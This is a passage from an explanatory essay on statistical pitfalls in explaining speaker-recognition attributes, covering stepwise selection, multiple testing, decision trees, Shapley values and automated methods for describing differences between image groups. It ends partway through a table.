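Ben-Amor and colleagues call A and B covariance matrices, but the formula gives Wilks' lambda only if both contain plain sums of squares, as they do here. Dividing each sum by its degrees of freedom first (4 within the groups and 1 between them) would give 4/17.5, or 0.23.

To obtain a p-value, the software converts λ into an *F statistic*, which grows with both the separation and the number of recordings. For two groups and n recordings, the first descriptor has

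F = (1 − λ)/λ × (n − 2)

which is 13.5/16 × 4 = 3.375 in the example. The p-value is 0.14, the same as for the t-test, because with one descriptor and two groups the tests are equivalent. The descriptor would not enter the list.

At later steps the software divides the new λ by the old one, so the ratio measures only what the new descriptor adds. In the breath example, noise during speech has a λ of about 0.83. Noise in the pauses has a λ of 1 on its own, but adding it lowers the joint λ to 0.5. The ratio is 0.6, and with 100 recordings F is about 65, so the descriptor enters easily. Stepwise selection can thus find descriptors that are useful only in combination with others, which would fail if tested one at a time.

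Strictly speaking, a procedure that only adds descriptors is *forward selection*. *The STEPDISC Procedure* (SAS Institute, 1999), a software manual, reserves "stepwise" for a procedure that also removes a descriptor when later additions make it unnecessary.

### Why a negligible difference passes

Suppose the groups are of equal size and a descriptor has a λ of 0.995, so that 99.5% of its variation lies within the groups. The group means then differ by 0.14 standard deviations. The AUC is 0.54, so a random recording from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group only 54% of the time. Whether the descriptor passes the test depends on the number of recordings.

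| Recordings | λ | F | p-value | Passes at 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.48 | no |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 5.0 | 0.025 | no |
| 10,000 | 0.995 | 50.2 | about 10⁻¹² | yes |

With 10,000 recordings, a gap of just over 0.05 standard deviations is enough to pass the significance threshold. BA-LR's collection has about a million extracts, so for a common attribute the threshold excludes very few descriptors. The p-value is correct, because a difference this large would rarely arise by chance among 10,000 independent recordings, but it does not measure whether the difference is large enough to help describe the attribute.

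However, BA-LR's extracts are not independent. With 185 extracts per speaker and a correlation of 0.5 between them, as assumed earlier, 10,000 extracts provide little more information than 100 independent recordings. Correcting for this reduces F from 50 to about 0.5, which makes the descriptor that had seemed highly significant indistinguishable from chance.

### Thousands of tests and a search for the best

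With 205 attributes and 88 descriptors, there are 18,040 pairs to test. If no descriptor were related to any attribute, about 180 pairs would still pass at the 0.01 level. The stepwise procedure tests the remaining descriptors again after each addition, so the true number of tests is larger.

Treating extracts as independent when they are not affects this count much more. On the same assumptions, it makes F about 93 times too large. About 79% of tests on unrelated descriptors would then pass, or some 14,000 pairs instead of 180. Even with a correlation of only 0.1, more than half would pass.

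Stepwise selection creates a further problem because it tests whichever descriptor looks best. The F table gives the probability that a descriptor chosen in advance will reach a given F value, but the largest of 88 values is more likely to reach it. If 88 unrelated descriptors were independent of each other, the probability that at least one passed at the 1% level in the first step would be 1 − 0.99⁸⁸, or 59%, so most attributes would receive a description even if the descriptor values were random numbers. Real descriptors overlap, which lowers the figure somewhat.

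Mundry and Nunn (2009), in *Stepwise Model Fitting and Statistical Inference*, demonstrated this with regression. They generated 1,000 sets of random outcomes and tried to predict them from up to ten random variables. With ten variables, stepwise selection produced a "significant" model almost 40% of the time. When they entered all the variables together and tested the whole model once, the error rate stayed at the intended 5%. The 40% is close to the chance of at least one false positive in ten separate tests at 0.05, so they conclude that the fault also affects stepwise discriminant analysis.

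Searching many descriptors for the best one can make a low p-value weaker evidence. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) presents a method that labels a unit of an image network with the concept that gives the highest AUC. For one unit, a poor label has a p-value of 0.35, while the labels the method chose have p-values below 0.005. But the method searched 1,473 candidates (1,000 object classes and 473 broader categories), and about seven of these would fall below 0.005 by chance. A chosen label's p-value therefore needs to be far lower than 0.005 to count as evidence.

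Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, looked for the numbers inside the language model BERT that change when a sentence changes in one respect, such as negation. They gave each number a score that depends mostly on its p-value, and did not correct for multiple tests because they used the p-values only for ranking. This is reasonable for deciding which number to examine first, but some number will rank first even when none differs significantly. For pairs of sentences that differed only by a synonym, the top number scored 0.875, above their 0.8 threshold for relevance, although their rank test showed no significant difference in any number.

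### Near-duplicates and missed pairs

Stepwise selection can leave out a descriptor that is related to the attribute. Suppose average pitch and median pitch each differ by half a standard deviation between the groups and have a correlation of 0.98 within them. With 1,000 recordings, either one has an F of about 62 on its own. Once one is on the list, the other's F drops to about 0.6 and the software leaves it out. Tiny differences in the sample determine which one enters, so two attributes that both depend on pitch can have different lists.

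The same happens with real voices. In *Explainability of speaker recognition system via phonetic traits*, Šuch, Azeem and colleagues studied another speaker network and summarised the differences between speakers' voices as positions on a few axes. They tried to explain the positions of 177 speakers on the main axis using the resonances of the "ee" vowel and the length of one vowel. The third resonance alone explained 44% of the variation. The first two together explained 68.1%, and adding the third raised this only to 68.2%. The final model includes the first two but not the third, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the third is unrelated to the axis. The axis also roughly separates women from men, so the model does not show whether the network depends on resonances or on something else that differs between the sexes.

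Omitting a near-duplicate descriptor is sensible for prediction. Guyon and Elisseeff point out that a set of useful variables "may exclude many redundant, but relevant, variables". When the goal is description, though, the omission can hide the descriptor that the attribute depends on. If the network responds to breathiness but the software measures breathiness poorly, the procedure can select a more accurately measured proxy first and then leave out breathiness because it adds too little.

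*The STEPDISC Procedure* warns that forward selection can also miss two descriptors that help only as a pair, because it adds one at a time. For example, the loudness of two neighbouring frequency bands might differ between the groups by 0.1 standard deviations each, in opposite directions, with a correlation of 0.98 between the bands. The difference between the bands would then separate the groups by one standard deviation. With 200 recordings, however, each band alone would have an F of 0.5, so neither would enter. With 10,000 recordings, F would be about 25 and both would enter. Large samples therefore help the search find such pairs, although they also admit trivial descriptors.

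Heiny and Mundform (2010), in *The Effectiveness of Stepwise Discriminant Analysis as a Post Hoc Procedure*, found that stepwise discriminant analysis generally worked poorly except with few variables, larger samples and low correlations. BA-LR has a large sample but 88 descriptors, many of them closely related. The biostatistician Frank Harrell has long opposed stepwise methods. His 1996 list of their faults, which East Carolina University reproduces, includes F tests that don't follow the claimed distribution and exaggerated measures of fit. On a statistics mailing list, Harrell (2013), in *stepwise discriminant analysis using wilks lambda*, advised against the version with Wilks' lambda unless detailed simulations supported its performance.

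### Remedies and their limits

Investigators can correct for the number of tests by dividing the threshold by that number. With this *Bonferroni correction*, a threshold of 0.01 becomes about 0.00000055 for 18,040 tests, and the chance of even one false link is at most 1% if each p-value is valid. In *A New Forward Discriminant Analysis Framework Based On Pillai's Trace and ULDA*, Wang (2024) found that forward selection admits more false variables as the number of noise variables grows, and that a Bonferroni correction brings this error back under control. A less strict option is to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false links among those reported, which misses fewer real links.

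Neither correction removes negligible differences. With 10,000 independent recordings, the descriptor with a λ of 0.995 easily passes the Bonferroni threshold. The corrections also don't help if the investigator counts extracts from the same speaker as independent. Under the earlier assumptions, about 60% of unrelated descriptors would still pass. The investigator can fix this by averaging each descriptor over a speaker's extracts and comparing speakers, or by using mixed-effects models, as Millot and colleagues did.

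She can set a minimum effect size to exclude negligible differences. *The STEPDISC Procedure* describes a threshold on the squared partial correlation, which is the share of the remaining variation between recordings that a new descriptor accounts for. For the first descriptor, the squared partial correlation is 1 − λ, or 0.005 in the example. According to the manual, a larger sample tends to admit more descriptors under a p-value threshold but has little effect under this one. She has to use her judgement to set the minimum. The manual also cites simulations in which p-value thresholds of 10% to 25% often gave the best classification, so a threshold that suits prediction can be far too loose for description.

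*Penalised regression* avoids adding descriptors one at a time. It fits all the weights together, choosing those that minimise

misfit + c × (sum of the absolute weights)

The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, and a larger c leaves a shorter list. The descriptors must first be on a common scale, or the penalty will depend on their units. This method can find the pair of frequency bands that forward selection missed, if c is small enough. It still tends to keep one of two near-duplicates and drop the other. *Ridge regression*, which penalises the squares of the weights instead, spreads the weight over both but leaves every descriptor in the list. Ordinary p-values for the selected descriptors remain invalid, because the same data determined the selection. Investigators can choose c by testing predictions on held-out speakers.

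The simplest way to get valid p-values after a search is to select descriptors on one set of speakers and test them on another. LIAvignon selects BA-LR's descriptors on the training collection, on the grounds that the information is stronger there. Those descriptors could then be tested on VoxCeleb1, which has 1,251 different speakers. Mundry and Nunn recommend testing the full set of descriptors before selecting any. For BA-LR, this would mean one test for each of the 205 attributes, and about two would be expected to pass at 0.01 by chance. An investigator can also run the whole search on shuffled attribute values to see what results it gives when the descriptors have no real relation to the attribute.

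Small changes in the data can change which descriptors stepwise selection picks and in what order, so Mundry and Nunn reject that order as a ranking of importance. Guyon and Elisseeff suggest repeating the analysis on random subsamples. For BA-LR, the investigator would draw perhaps 100 random halves of the speakers, rerun the selection on each, and count how often each descriptor appears. A descriptor that appears in 95 runs is a better candidate than one that appears in 20. Near-duplicates split the count. For example, average and median pitch might each appear in 50 runs, although every run includes one or the other. Counting how often each family of descriptors appears, such as pitch, formants or jitter, solves this.

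Resampling cannot remove a confounder that is present throughout the collection. In the earlier example of headset hiss, nearly every random half of the speakers would have the same imbalance between women and men, so the software would select pitch almost every time.

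## Training a readable classifier to separate the groups

A decision tree, unlike the weighted sum that stepwise selection produces, can represent an attribute that appears only in women with low voices and men with high ones, because its later questions can depend on the answers to earlier ones. Ben-Amor and colleagues train one tree for each of BA-LR's 205 attributes. They chose trees for being fast, simple and "explainable by nature", and they treat stepwise selection as a simpler, less powerful check on the result.

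### Growing a tree

An invented collection has 400 recordings, half of which have the attribute. This small example uses only two yes/no descriptors, which record whether the voice is high or low and whether it sounds noisy or clear.

| Recordings | Number | With the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| High, noisy | 100 | 90 |
| High, clear | 100 | 50 |
| Low, noisy | 100 | 30 |
| Low, clear | 100 | 30 |

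The software builds the tree in three steps.

1. It tries every descriptor as the first question and measures how mixed the resulting parts are. A common measure is *Gini impurity*, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of recordings with the attribute. It is 0.5 for an even mix and 0 for a pure part. Splitting by pitch gives parts with 70% and 30%, each with an impurity of 0.42. Splitting by noise gives 60% and 40%, with an impurity of 0.48. Pitch therefore becomes the first question.
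2. It repeats the search within each part. Among high voices, noise separates 90% from 50%. Among low voices, noise makes no difference, so that branch ends.
3. It gives each end point an output, which is the share of its recordings with the attribute: 0.9, 0.5 or 0.3.

For a descriptor measured on a scale, such as pitch in hertz, the software also tries many cut-offs. Real trees can be too large to take in at a glance; one that Millot and colleagues trained has 14 levels of questions. Investigators therefore need a summary of how much each descriptor matters.

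If we follow a recording down the tree and credit each descriptor with the change in output after its question, the credit depends on the order of the questions. For a high, noisy voice, the pitch question raises the output from the average of 0.5 to 0.7, and the noise question raises it from 0.7 to 0.9, so each descriptor gets 0.2. Another tree could ask about noise first and give exactly the same outputs, but credit noise with 0.1 and pitch with 0.3.

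### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

*Shapley values* avoid this problem by averaging over all the orders. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's gains among its members. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the formula for the share of descriptor i:

φᵢ = (1 / M!) × Σ [v(S and i) − v(S)]

M is the number of descriptors, and the sum runs over all M! orders in which they could be added. S is the set of descriptors that come before i in a given order. v(S) is the model's expected output when only the descriptors in S are known.

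For the high, noisy voice, the expected output is 0.5 with nothing known, 0.7 with only the pitch known, 0.6 with only the noise known and 0.9 with both.

- If pitch comes first, it adds 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and noise adds 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.
- If noise comes first, it adds 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, and pitch adds 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.
- The averages are 0.25 for pitch and 0.15 for noise.

Together they make 0.4, the difference between this recording's output and the average. The same calculation for the other recordings gives:

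| Recording | Output | Pitch | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, noisy | 0.9 | +0.25 | +0.15 |
| High, clear | 0.5 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Low, noisy | 0.3 | −0.25 | +0.05 |
| Low, clear | 0.3 | −0.15 | −0.05 |

Noise gets a little credit even for low voices, where the tree doesn't test noise, because noise still changes the expected output when the pitch is unknown.

With 88 descriptors, there are about 10¹³⁴ possible orders. Ben-Amor and colleagues used TreeExplainer, a program that uses the tree's structure to calculate the values without going through every order.

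### When positive and negative credit cancel

Shapley values apply to one recording at a time. To describe a whole attribute, Ben-Amor and colleagues average each descriptor's values over the recordings and turn the averages into shares:

contribution of j = (mean Shapley value of j) / (sum of the mean Shapley values of all descriptors)

As printed, the formula averages the values with their signs. In the invented example, the averages for pitch and noise are then both zero, so each share is zero divided by zero. This will happen with other trees too, because the values for one recording add up to its output minus a base value, as the software company Seldon explains in its documentation, and the base value is usually the average output. If investigators average over the recordings that supplied the base value, the denominator must be zero. If they use other recordings, it may be close to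 zero and produce absurd shares. For example, averages of 0.010, −0.008 and 0.001 become shares of 333%, −267% and 33%.

The remedy is to average the absolute values. In the example, pitch then averages 0.2 and noise 0.1, so their shares are 67% and 33%. These percentages do not show whether high or low pitch goes with the attribute, so the mapping has to include the direction separately.

According to LIAvignon's instructions, the script attribute_explainer.py calculates the contributions, but the instructions don't specify which average it takes. The published results suggest that it averages absolute values, because Ben-Amor and colleagues pick out the descriptors that make up 75% of the contributions, which would make little sense if some contributions were negative. Anyone relying on the percentages should confirm this in the script.

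Positive and negative values can also cancel when the software returns one set of values for "present" and another for "absent". In *SHAP values, SHALL values*, a worked example from the Python library pyAgrum, one variable has a value of 0.203 for one class and −0.203 for the other. Averaging over both classes would give every descriptor a contribution of zero. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents this too.

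### How well the BA-LR trees match the network

Ben-Amor and colleagues trained the trees on VoxCeleb2 and tested them on the new speakers of VoxCeleb1. Training accuracy ranged from 0.6 to 0.97, depending on the attribute, and accuracy on the new speakers was 0.11 lower on average. They regard these accuracies as relatively high and the drop as small.

The groups are balanced, so random guessing would have an accuracy of 0.5. In 100 recordings, guessing would produce about 50 mistakes, while the weakest tree, with an accuracy of 0.6, would make 40, a fifth fewer. If that tree is wrong equally often in both groups, its answers remove about 3% of the uncertainty about whether the attribute is present, measured by mutual information. The same calculation gives 81% for a tree with an accuracy of 0.97. If the weakest tree's accuracy fell by the average 0.11 on new speakers, it would do no better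 than guessing.

The contributions don't show this difference, because they add up to 100% for every attribute. A tree that barely beats chance produces a list that looks as complete as one from a nearly perfect tree. In the invented example, pitch has a contribution of 67%, but the tree classifies only 70% of the recordings correctly, so it would be wrong to say that "pitch explains 67% of the attribute". A report should therefore give the tree's accuracy on new speakers next to each list of contributions.

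The trees were more accurate for rarer attributes. Ben-Amor and colleagues conclude that the descriptors best capture the attributes that discriminate most between speakers. That would be useful in court, where a match on a rare attribute is generally stronger evidence. But a rarer attribute has a smaller positive group, and a tree can memorise a few hundred voices more easily than a few thousand. Training accuracy could rise with rarity for this reason alone, so accuracy on VoxCeleb1, whose speakers were not in the training data, is better evidence for their conclusion.

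The way of forming the groups also makes the trees look more faithful to the network than they are. Both groups leave out recordings that lack the attribute but come from speakers who have it in other recordings. A tree that perfectly recognised which speakers have BA9, but gave the same answer for all of a speaker's recordings, would therefore score 100% on the two groups. About 40% of speakers have BA9, and it is missing from 46% of their recordings, so the tree would be wrong on about 18% of the whole collection. For BA207, which more speakers have and which is missing from a larger share of their recordings, such a tree would be wrong on about 59%. Investigators should measure fidelity on all recordings of new speakers as well as on the two groups.

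### Agreement between two methods

Ben-Amor and colleagues checked the trees by comparing the descriptors that made up 75% of each tree's contributions with the list from stepwise selection. The two matched on about 80%, which the researchers say "strengthens confidence in the attribute description".

The significance of an 80% overlap between the two lists depends on their length. In a collection of a million extracts, the stepwise threshold excludes few descriptors. If it let through 70 of the 88, a list drawn at random from the 88 would also share about 80% of its descriptors with the stepwise list, on average.

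Even much stronger agreement between the two methods would not reveal confounders. Because the methods make different assumptions, a descriptor that ranks high in both is unlikely to be an artifact of either one, but both were applied to the same recordings in the same groups. In the earlier example of headset hiss, the tree would split on pitch first and stepwise selection would add pitch first, even though pitch has no effect on the network. Any other method applied to the same table would also select pitch. Exposing the confounder requires different recordings, such as groups matched on microphone type or a collection in which women and men used the same equipment.

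### From the tree to the network

Shapley values divide up the output of the tree, and the tree only approximates the network. In the headset example, the tree's single test is whether the pitch is above 160 hertz, so pitch receives all of the credit. This is correct for the tree but wrong for the network, which agrees with the tree on 80% of the recordings.

A tree with high fidelity can still name the wrong property. If every woman and no man had used a headset, the same tree would agree with the network on every recording, even though pitch has no effect on the attribute. Low fidelity does show that a description is incomplete.

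### Two definitions, and a question neither answers

Adding microphone type to the descriptors does not solve the problem in the collection where every woman and no man used a headset, because the columns for "high voice" and "headset" are identical. The tree needs only one of them, and if it uses "high voice", it does not show how much credit the headset should get.

The answer depends on what "only the headset is known" means in the Shapley formula. Chen and colleagues distinguish two definitions.

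- *Observational*: average the model's output over the recordings that actually have the known value. All the headset recordings have high voices, so the expected output is 1.
- *Interventional*: fix the known descriptor and draw the others independently of it from the whole collection, even if this produces combinations that never occur. Half of the voices drawn are high, so the expected output is 0.5.

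For a woman's recording, the calculation is:

| | Observational | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only "high voice" known | 1 | 1 |
| Only "headset" known | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 |
| Credit for "high voice" | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Credit for "headset" | 0.25 | 0 |

The interventional values assign all the credit to the descriptor in the tree, while the observational values split it equally between the two descriptors because they carry the same information. Chen and colleagues argue that each definition suits a different purpose, and call the interventional one "true to the model" and the observational one "true to the data".

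They support this with several experiments. In a health survey of 25,535 people, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index, which was not in the model, received no interventional credit but did receive observational credit because it is correlated with the variables in the model. For a model that predicts loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features and set the highest-ranked ones to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. Finally, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking found more of the 40 because the model had used other, correlated genes in place of some of them.

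For BA-LR, an explanation that is true to the model is true to the tree. In the headset example, the network responds to hiss. If it had responded to pitch instead, the attribute values in this collection would have been the same, and so would the investigator's table, tree and Shapley values under both definitions. Neither set of Shapley values can therefore show which property the network uses. The observational values at least indicate that the data cannot distinguish hiss from pitch. TreeExplainer gives no such indication, because it assigns zero to any descriptor that is not in the tree. If jitter has a contribution of zero for some BA-LR attribute, that may only mean that the tree contains a similar measure instead.

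### Equally good trees with different questions

Near-duplicate columns, such as average and median pitch, cause the same trouble as identical ones. Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022) point out in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* that penalised regression and ridge regression make the same predictions when trained on a pair of identical variables, although penalised regression puts all the importance on one variable and ridge regression divides it equally.

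Harel and colleagues also prove a more general result about importance scores with the properties of Shapley values. Unless such a score is zero for every variable, it cannot guarantee that each variable is as important in a model as it is in the data, even if the model predicts the data perfectly. Their proof uses a person's height in centimetres and in inches, which are equally informative about the world, although a model may use only one of them.

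Decision trees are especially sensitive to small changes in the training data, because the first question affects all the later ones. If pitch and loudness separate the groups almost equally well, removing a few speakers can change which comes first, and the rest of the tree then changes too. The resulting trees may also make different predictions. If two trees each match the network on 80% of 1,000 recordings, but their 200 errors fall on different recordings, they disagree with each other on 400.

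Publishing a single tree hides these alternatives. An investigator can train many trees on random halves of the speakers, keep those whose accuracy on new speakers is close to the best, and report the range of each descriptor's contribution. If pitch contributes between 30% and 35% in all of them, its figure depends little on which tree is published, whereas a range of 0% to 60% would make the figure from any one tree a poor guide to how much pitch matters.

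### Treating related measures as a family

Ben-Amor and colleagues add up the contributions of descriptors within families, such as pitch, each formant, jitter and shimmer, so the result depends less on which measure of pitch the tree contains. They find that the important families differ between attributes, and take this as evidence that the attributes carry different phonetic information.

Whealing, Gaizauskas and Hain (2026), in *Asymmetric Correspondence Learning for Lexical and Style Embeddings*, grouped the measures at an earlier stage. They trained a network to turn recordings of single words into two lists of numbers, one for the word and one for the speaker's style. They clustered the recordings by the similarity of these numbers, then trained a *random forest*, a set of 250 decision trees that vote, to predict each recording's cluster from the 88 acoustic measures that BA-LR uses.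 They divided the measures into 11 families and tested each family.

1. Measure how well the forest predicts the clusters of recordings not used for training.
2. Shuffle all the variables in one family among the recordings, using the same new order for each variable. A recording then receives all of its pitch measures from one other recording.
3. Measure how much worse the forest's predictions become, and average this loss over five shuffles.

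Shuffling one variable at a time can be misleading. If only average pitch is shuffled, the forest can still use median pitch and may lose little accuracy. The same happens in reverse, so both seem unimportant. Shuffling one alone also creates impossible recordings, with a high average pitch and a low median. Shuffling related variables together avoids both problems.

Pitch dominated the style clusters. The word clusters depended mainly on measures of the frequency spectrum, which the shape of the vocal tract affects. To compare results, Whealing and colleagues divide each family's loss by the sum of the absolute losses, so the denominator cannot cancel to zero as it can in the BA-LR formula. But this again produces relative shares, which should be reported with the forest's accuracy.

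As they acknowledge, families can still overlap. For example, each formant is a separate family, although a longer vocal tract lowers all of them. Shuffling pitch alone can also combine a woman's pitch with a man's formants. The losses from shuffling show what the forest depends on, which may differ from what the network depends on.

### Guessing traits from the attributes

In 2025, Millot and colleagues reversed the direction and trained trees to predict a speaker's age group and phonation type, as well as gender, from the attributes. They used about 520 three-second extracts from 79 French speakers, 63 in the training set and 16 in the test set. They used TreeExplainer to find the attributes that contributed most to each tree, then trained new trees on only the top five or ten.

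| Trait | Random guess | Always the most common answer | All attributes | Top ten | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | about 66% | 86% | 91% | 88% |
| Age group | 33% | about 44% | 45% | 60% | 48% |
| Phonation type | 33% | about 38% | 49% | 41% | 36% |

Millot and colleagues compare their results with a random guess. The column for the most common answer, which I derived from the make-up of their data, is a stricter comparison. The gender result is still strong by that standard, and a tree with only two levels of questions reached 88%. The age result with all the attributes is hardly better than always answering "over 60".

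The test set has only 86 extracts, about five per speaker, so a single speaker can change the accuracy by six percentage points. Gender accuracy rose from 86% to 91%, a difference of about four extracts. Age accuracy rose from 45% to 60%, a difference of about 13 extracts, or two to three speakers.

The age tree did better on the test extracts when it used fewer attributes. With all the attributes, it classified every training extract correctly but only 45% of the test extracts, which means that it had largely memorised its training speakers. With ten attributes it had less to memorise, and its accuracy was 80% in training and 60% in the test. For phonation type, however, discarding attributes lowered the accuracy. Millot and colleagues suggest that age and phonation may be spread over several attributes as finer acoustic features.

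They also conclude that each main trait has its own subset of attributes, because the three top-ten lists share only BA144 and BA193. But three lists of ten drawn at random from about 206 attributes would also share only one or two, so the small overlap is weak evidence for this conclusion.

The lists also differ from what Millot, Gendrot and Bonastre found in 2024, if the attributes have the same numbers in both studies. They found that BA5, BA85 and BA51 were significantly linked to measures of creaky or breathy voice, but none of the three is in the top ten for phonation. They also linked BA141 and BA157 to sex, but neither is in the top ten for gender, and BA157 is in the list for age. The speakers were partly different, and a tree needs only one of several attributes that carry the same information. An attribute's absence from such a list is therefore no evidence that it is unrelated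 to the trait.

### Why a trait can be decodable but unused

A tree may predict a speaker's age group from recording conditions instead of signs of age in the voice. Millot and colleagues combined several collections of recordings, and 123 of their 154 extracts by speakers under 30 came from a single one, PTSVOX, which supplied none by older speakers. If some attributes respond to the microphones or rooms used for PTSVOX, a tree can use them to classify speakers as young. Similarly, 102 of the 150 creaky extracts came from recordings that one of the researchers had gathered. Keeping each speaker in either the training set or the test set does not prevent this, because the same collections can appear in both.

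An attribute can also help a tree predict a trait without carrying any information about that trait on its own. Suppose one attribute is active whenever a recording has breath or echo, and another is active only when it has echo. Breath and echo each occur in half of the recordings, independently of each other, so the echo attribute alone carries no information about breath. But if the first attribute is active and the echo attribute is not, the speaker must be breathy. For a breathy recording without echo, the echo attribute gets a third of the credit under the observational definition. Millot and colleagues assume that an attribute that helps predict a trait encodes at least part of it, so the echo attribute would count as encoding breathiness, although it responds only to the room.

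In *Explaining Deep Learning Embeddings for Speech Emotion Recognition*, Dixit, Catania and colleagues (2024) tried to identify more closely what a classifier uses. They studied WavLM, a speech network that represents each recording by 1,024 numbers. For each emotion, they found the 20 to 130 numbers most useful for distinguishing it from neutral speech. They then checked which acoustic variables they could predict better from these numbers than from all 1,024. Measures of energy, such as loudness, generally ranked highest, and they inferred that these were the most relevant to recognising emotion.

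Concentrating on the useful numbers rules out information in the network that is irrelevant to the task, but it does not rule out confounders. Angry speech is usually louder than neutral speech, so numbers that distinguish anger will tend to predict loudness even if they respond to something else, such as tension in the voice. Dixit and colleagues caution that the classifier might be using information beyond the acoustic variables they tested, and their results make this plausible. In one collection of acted speech, a classifier using the 88 acoustic variables scored 62.4 out of 100 for disgust, while one using WavLM's numbers scored 98.8.

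A failure to decode a trait is equally hard to interpret. Whealing and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify the spoken word from their network's style numbers, and it was right only 0.17% of the time. But when they clustered the same numbers, the clusters matched the words with a score of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The style numbers therefore contained information about the word that the linear classifier could not extract. The low accuracy for age in the BA-LR study could likewise reflect the limits of a small decision tree trained on 63 speakers, rather than a lack of information about age in the attributes.

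## Descriptions written by people and language models

Stepwise selection and decision trees can choose only among descriptors that investigators have already listed and measured. For photographs, X-rays and texts, investigators often have no such list. They can instead show people or a language model examples from both groups and ask what differs. The answers are guesses from a few examples, so investigators need to test them on many more.

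### Propose and rank

*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) automated this procedure for images. Its system, VisDiff, adapts an earlier method for comparing texts and has two stages.

1. *Propose.* VisDiff draws 20 images at random from each group, and a captioning model writes a short description of each one. The language model GPT-4 receives the 40 captions and lists ten properties that seem more common in the positive group. Two more rounds with new samples bring the list to as many as 30 candidates.
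2. *Rank.* CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, gives every image in both full groups a number for how well it fits each candidate. VisDiff ranks the candidates by AUC. It discards candidates whose scores do not differ significantly between the groups.

In the ranking step, CLIP scores every image for "people posing for a picture", which makes the phrase a descriptor with a value for each image, like pitch in BA-LR. The same cautions therefore apply. With 30 candidates and VisDiff's threshold of 0.05, one or two useless ones would pass by chance.

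Dunlap and colleagues tested VisDiff on 187 pairs of image groups with a known difference. One easy pair compares dogs playing in a park with cats playing in a park, and one hard pair compares men wearing Rolex watches with men wearing Omega watches. On the 50 hard pairs, the top-ranked description was correct 61% of the time, counting a partial match as half. The best of the top five descriptions scored 80%. Without the ranking stage, these figures fell to 54% and 68%.

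An unknown attribute is likely to be harder to describe than these pairs. GPT-4 wrote the captions for 150 of them, and Dunlap and colleagues collected images to match, so the test consists mostly of differences that GPT-4 can put into words. BA9 may not correspond to any phrase that a language model would generate. The hard groups also contain only 100 images each, so three samples of 20 cover about half of a group, and the ranking stage reuses many of the images from which the candidates were generated.

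Testing a description on held-out images shows whether it applies beyond the images that suggested it. When Dunlap and colleagues compared two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, they proposed differences using images from one set of prompts and checked them on images from another. "Vibrant colors" had an AUC of 0.72 on the first set and 0.70 on the second, so this difference also held for new images.

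### Rare differences

If only 1% of the positive group has some property, a sample of 20 images contains no example of it 82% of the time, and three such samples contain none 55% of the time. Even if one of those 60 images shows the property, that gives a language model little basis for reporting it as a difference between the groups.

Ranking by AUC also favours common properties. A property found in 5% of positives and no negatives has an AUC of 0.525, even with a perfect detector. One found in 55% of positives and 45% of negatives ranks higher, with an AUC of 0.55, although only the first is exclusive to positives.

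Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, measured how rarity affects descriptions of the differences between groups of driving images. They cut out single objects, such as cars or pedestrians, so that each comparison involved one kind of object. On 60 pairs built from human annotations, the best two-stage version of their method ranked a correct description first 60% of the time. They then diluted both groups with images from a third set. Accuracy held up until about half of the images were additions, then dropped quickly, and no version was reliable for very rare differences. In one driving collection, only 42 of 784,444 annotated vehicles are ambulances, so three random samples of 20 vehicles would together include an ambulance about 0.3% of the time.

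One remedy is to search the full groups before asking for descriptions. *LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) does this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that represents a model's internal activity with many units, called *latents*, only a few of which are active at once. The method runs every image through CLIP and the autoencoder, finds the latents whose activity differs most between the groups, and labels each one with the dictionary words closest to it in CLIP.

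Flora and colleagues tested LatentDiff on pairs of photograph groups. In one pair, for example, every photograph showed a dog, but some in one group also contained a surfboard and some in the other a motorcycle. The extra objects appeared in roughly 5% to 50% of the images. They scored each answer by its similarity in meaning to the object's name, where 1 is identical. On 90 pairs, LatentDiff averaged 0.55 and VisDiff 0.30. VisDiff tended to do worse as the objects became rarer, while LatentDiff did not.

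LatentDiff's average score of 0.55 measures how close its answers were to the expected ones, not how often it named the object. In one comparison, the expected answer was "horse", and LatentDiff's answer, "pasture", scored 0.58. An average answer is therefore about as close as a related word, which may be a useful clue but could also mislead.

LatentDiff can miss objects for which the autoencoder has no latent. Flora and colleagues therefore added a second search, which trains a classifier to tell the groups apart and captions only the ten images most typical of each group. Combining the two searches raised the average to 0.68. An investigator of BA-LR could likewise listen first to the recordings that best distinguish the groups, rather than to a random sample.

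### Guesses, and properties the ranker cannot detect

A language model asked for a difference between two groups will usually give one, even if the groups are the same. Truetsch and colleagues tested a version without a separate ranker, in which one model received 100 images from each group and returned a ranked list. They then swapped half the images between the groups, so that the groups no longer differed. The model still gave the original difference for 35% of the pairs. Truetsch and colleagues suggest that it recognised two kinds of image within the mixture, such as parked and moving cars, and reported them as a difference between the groups. The separate ranker largely prevented this error because it averages over each full group.

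General knowledge can also make a guess look like a finding. For images of pedestrians in Singapore and Boston, Truetsch and colleagues' system proposed the description "people wearing t-shirts", which had an AUC below 0.55. Their supporting evidence includes average temperatures of 27.8°C in Singapore and 11.0°C in Boston. These temperatures make the description plausible, but they would equally support a guess made without seeing the images. Counting T-shirts in a sample of images from both groups would be a better check.

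The ranker can fail too, by discarding a correct description. In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted VisDiff to chest X-rays and tested it on 57 pairs of groups whose differences radiologists had approved. They added improvements one after another, and the table shows selected stages. "Anywhere in the list" counts a correct description at any rank.

| Version | Correct description first | Anywhere in the list |
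|---|---|---|
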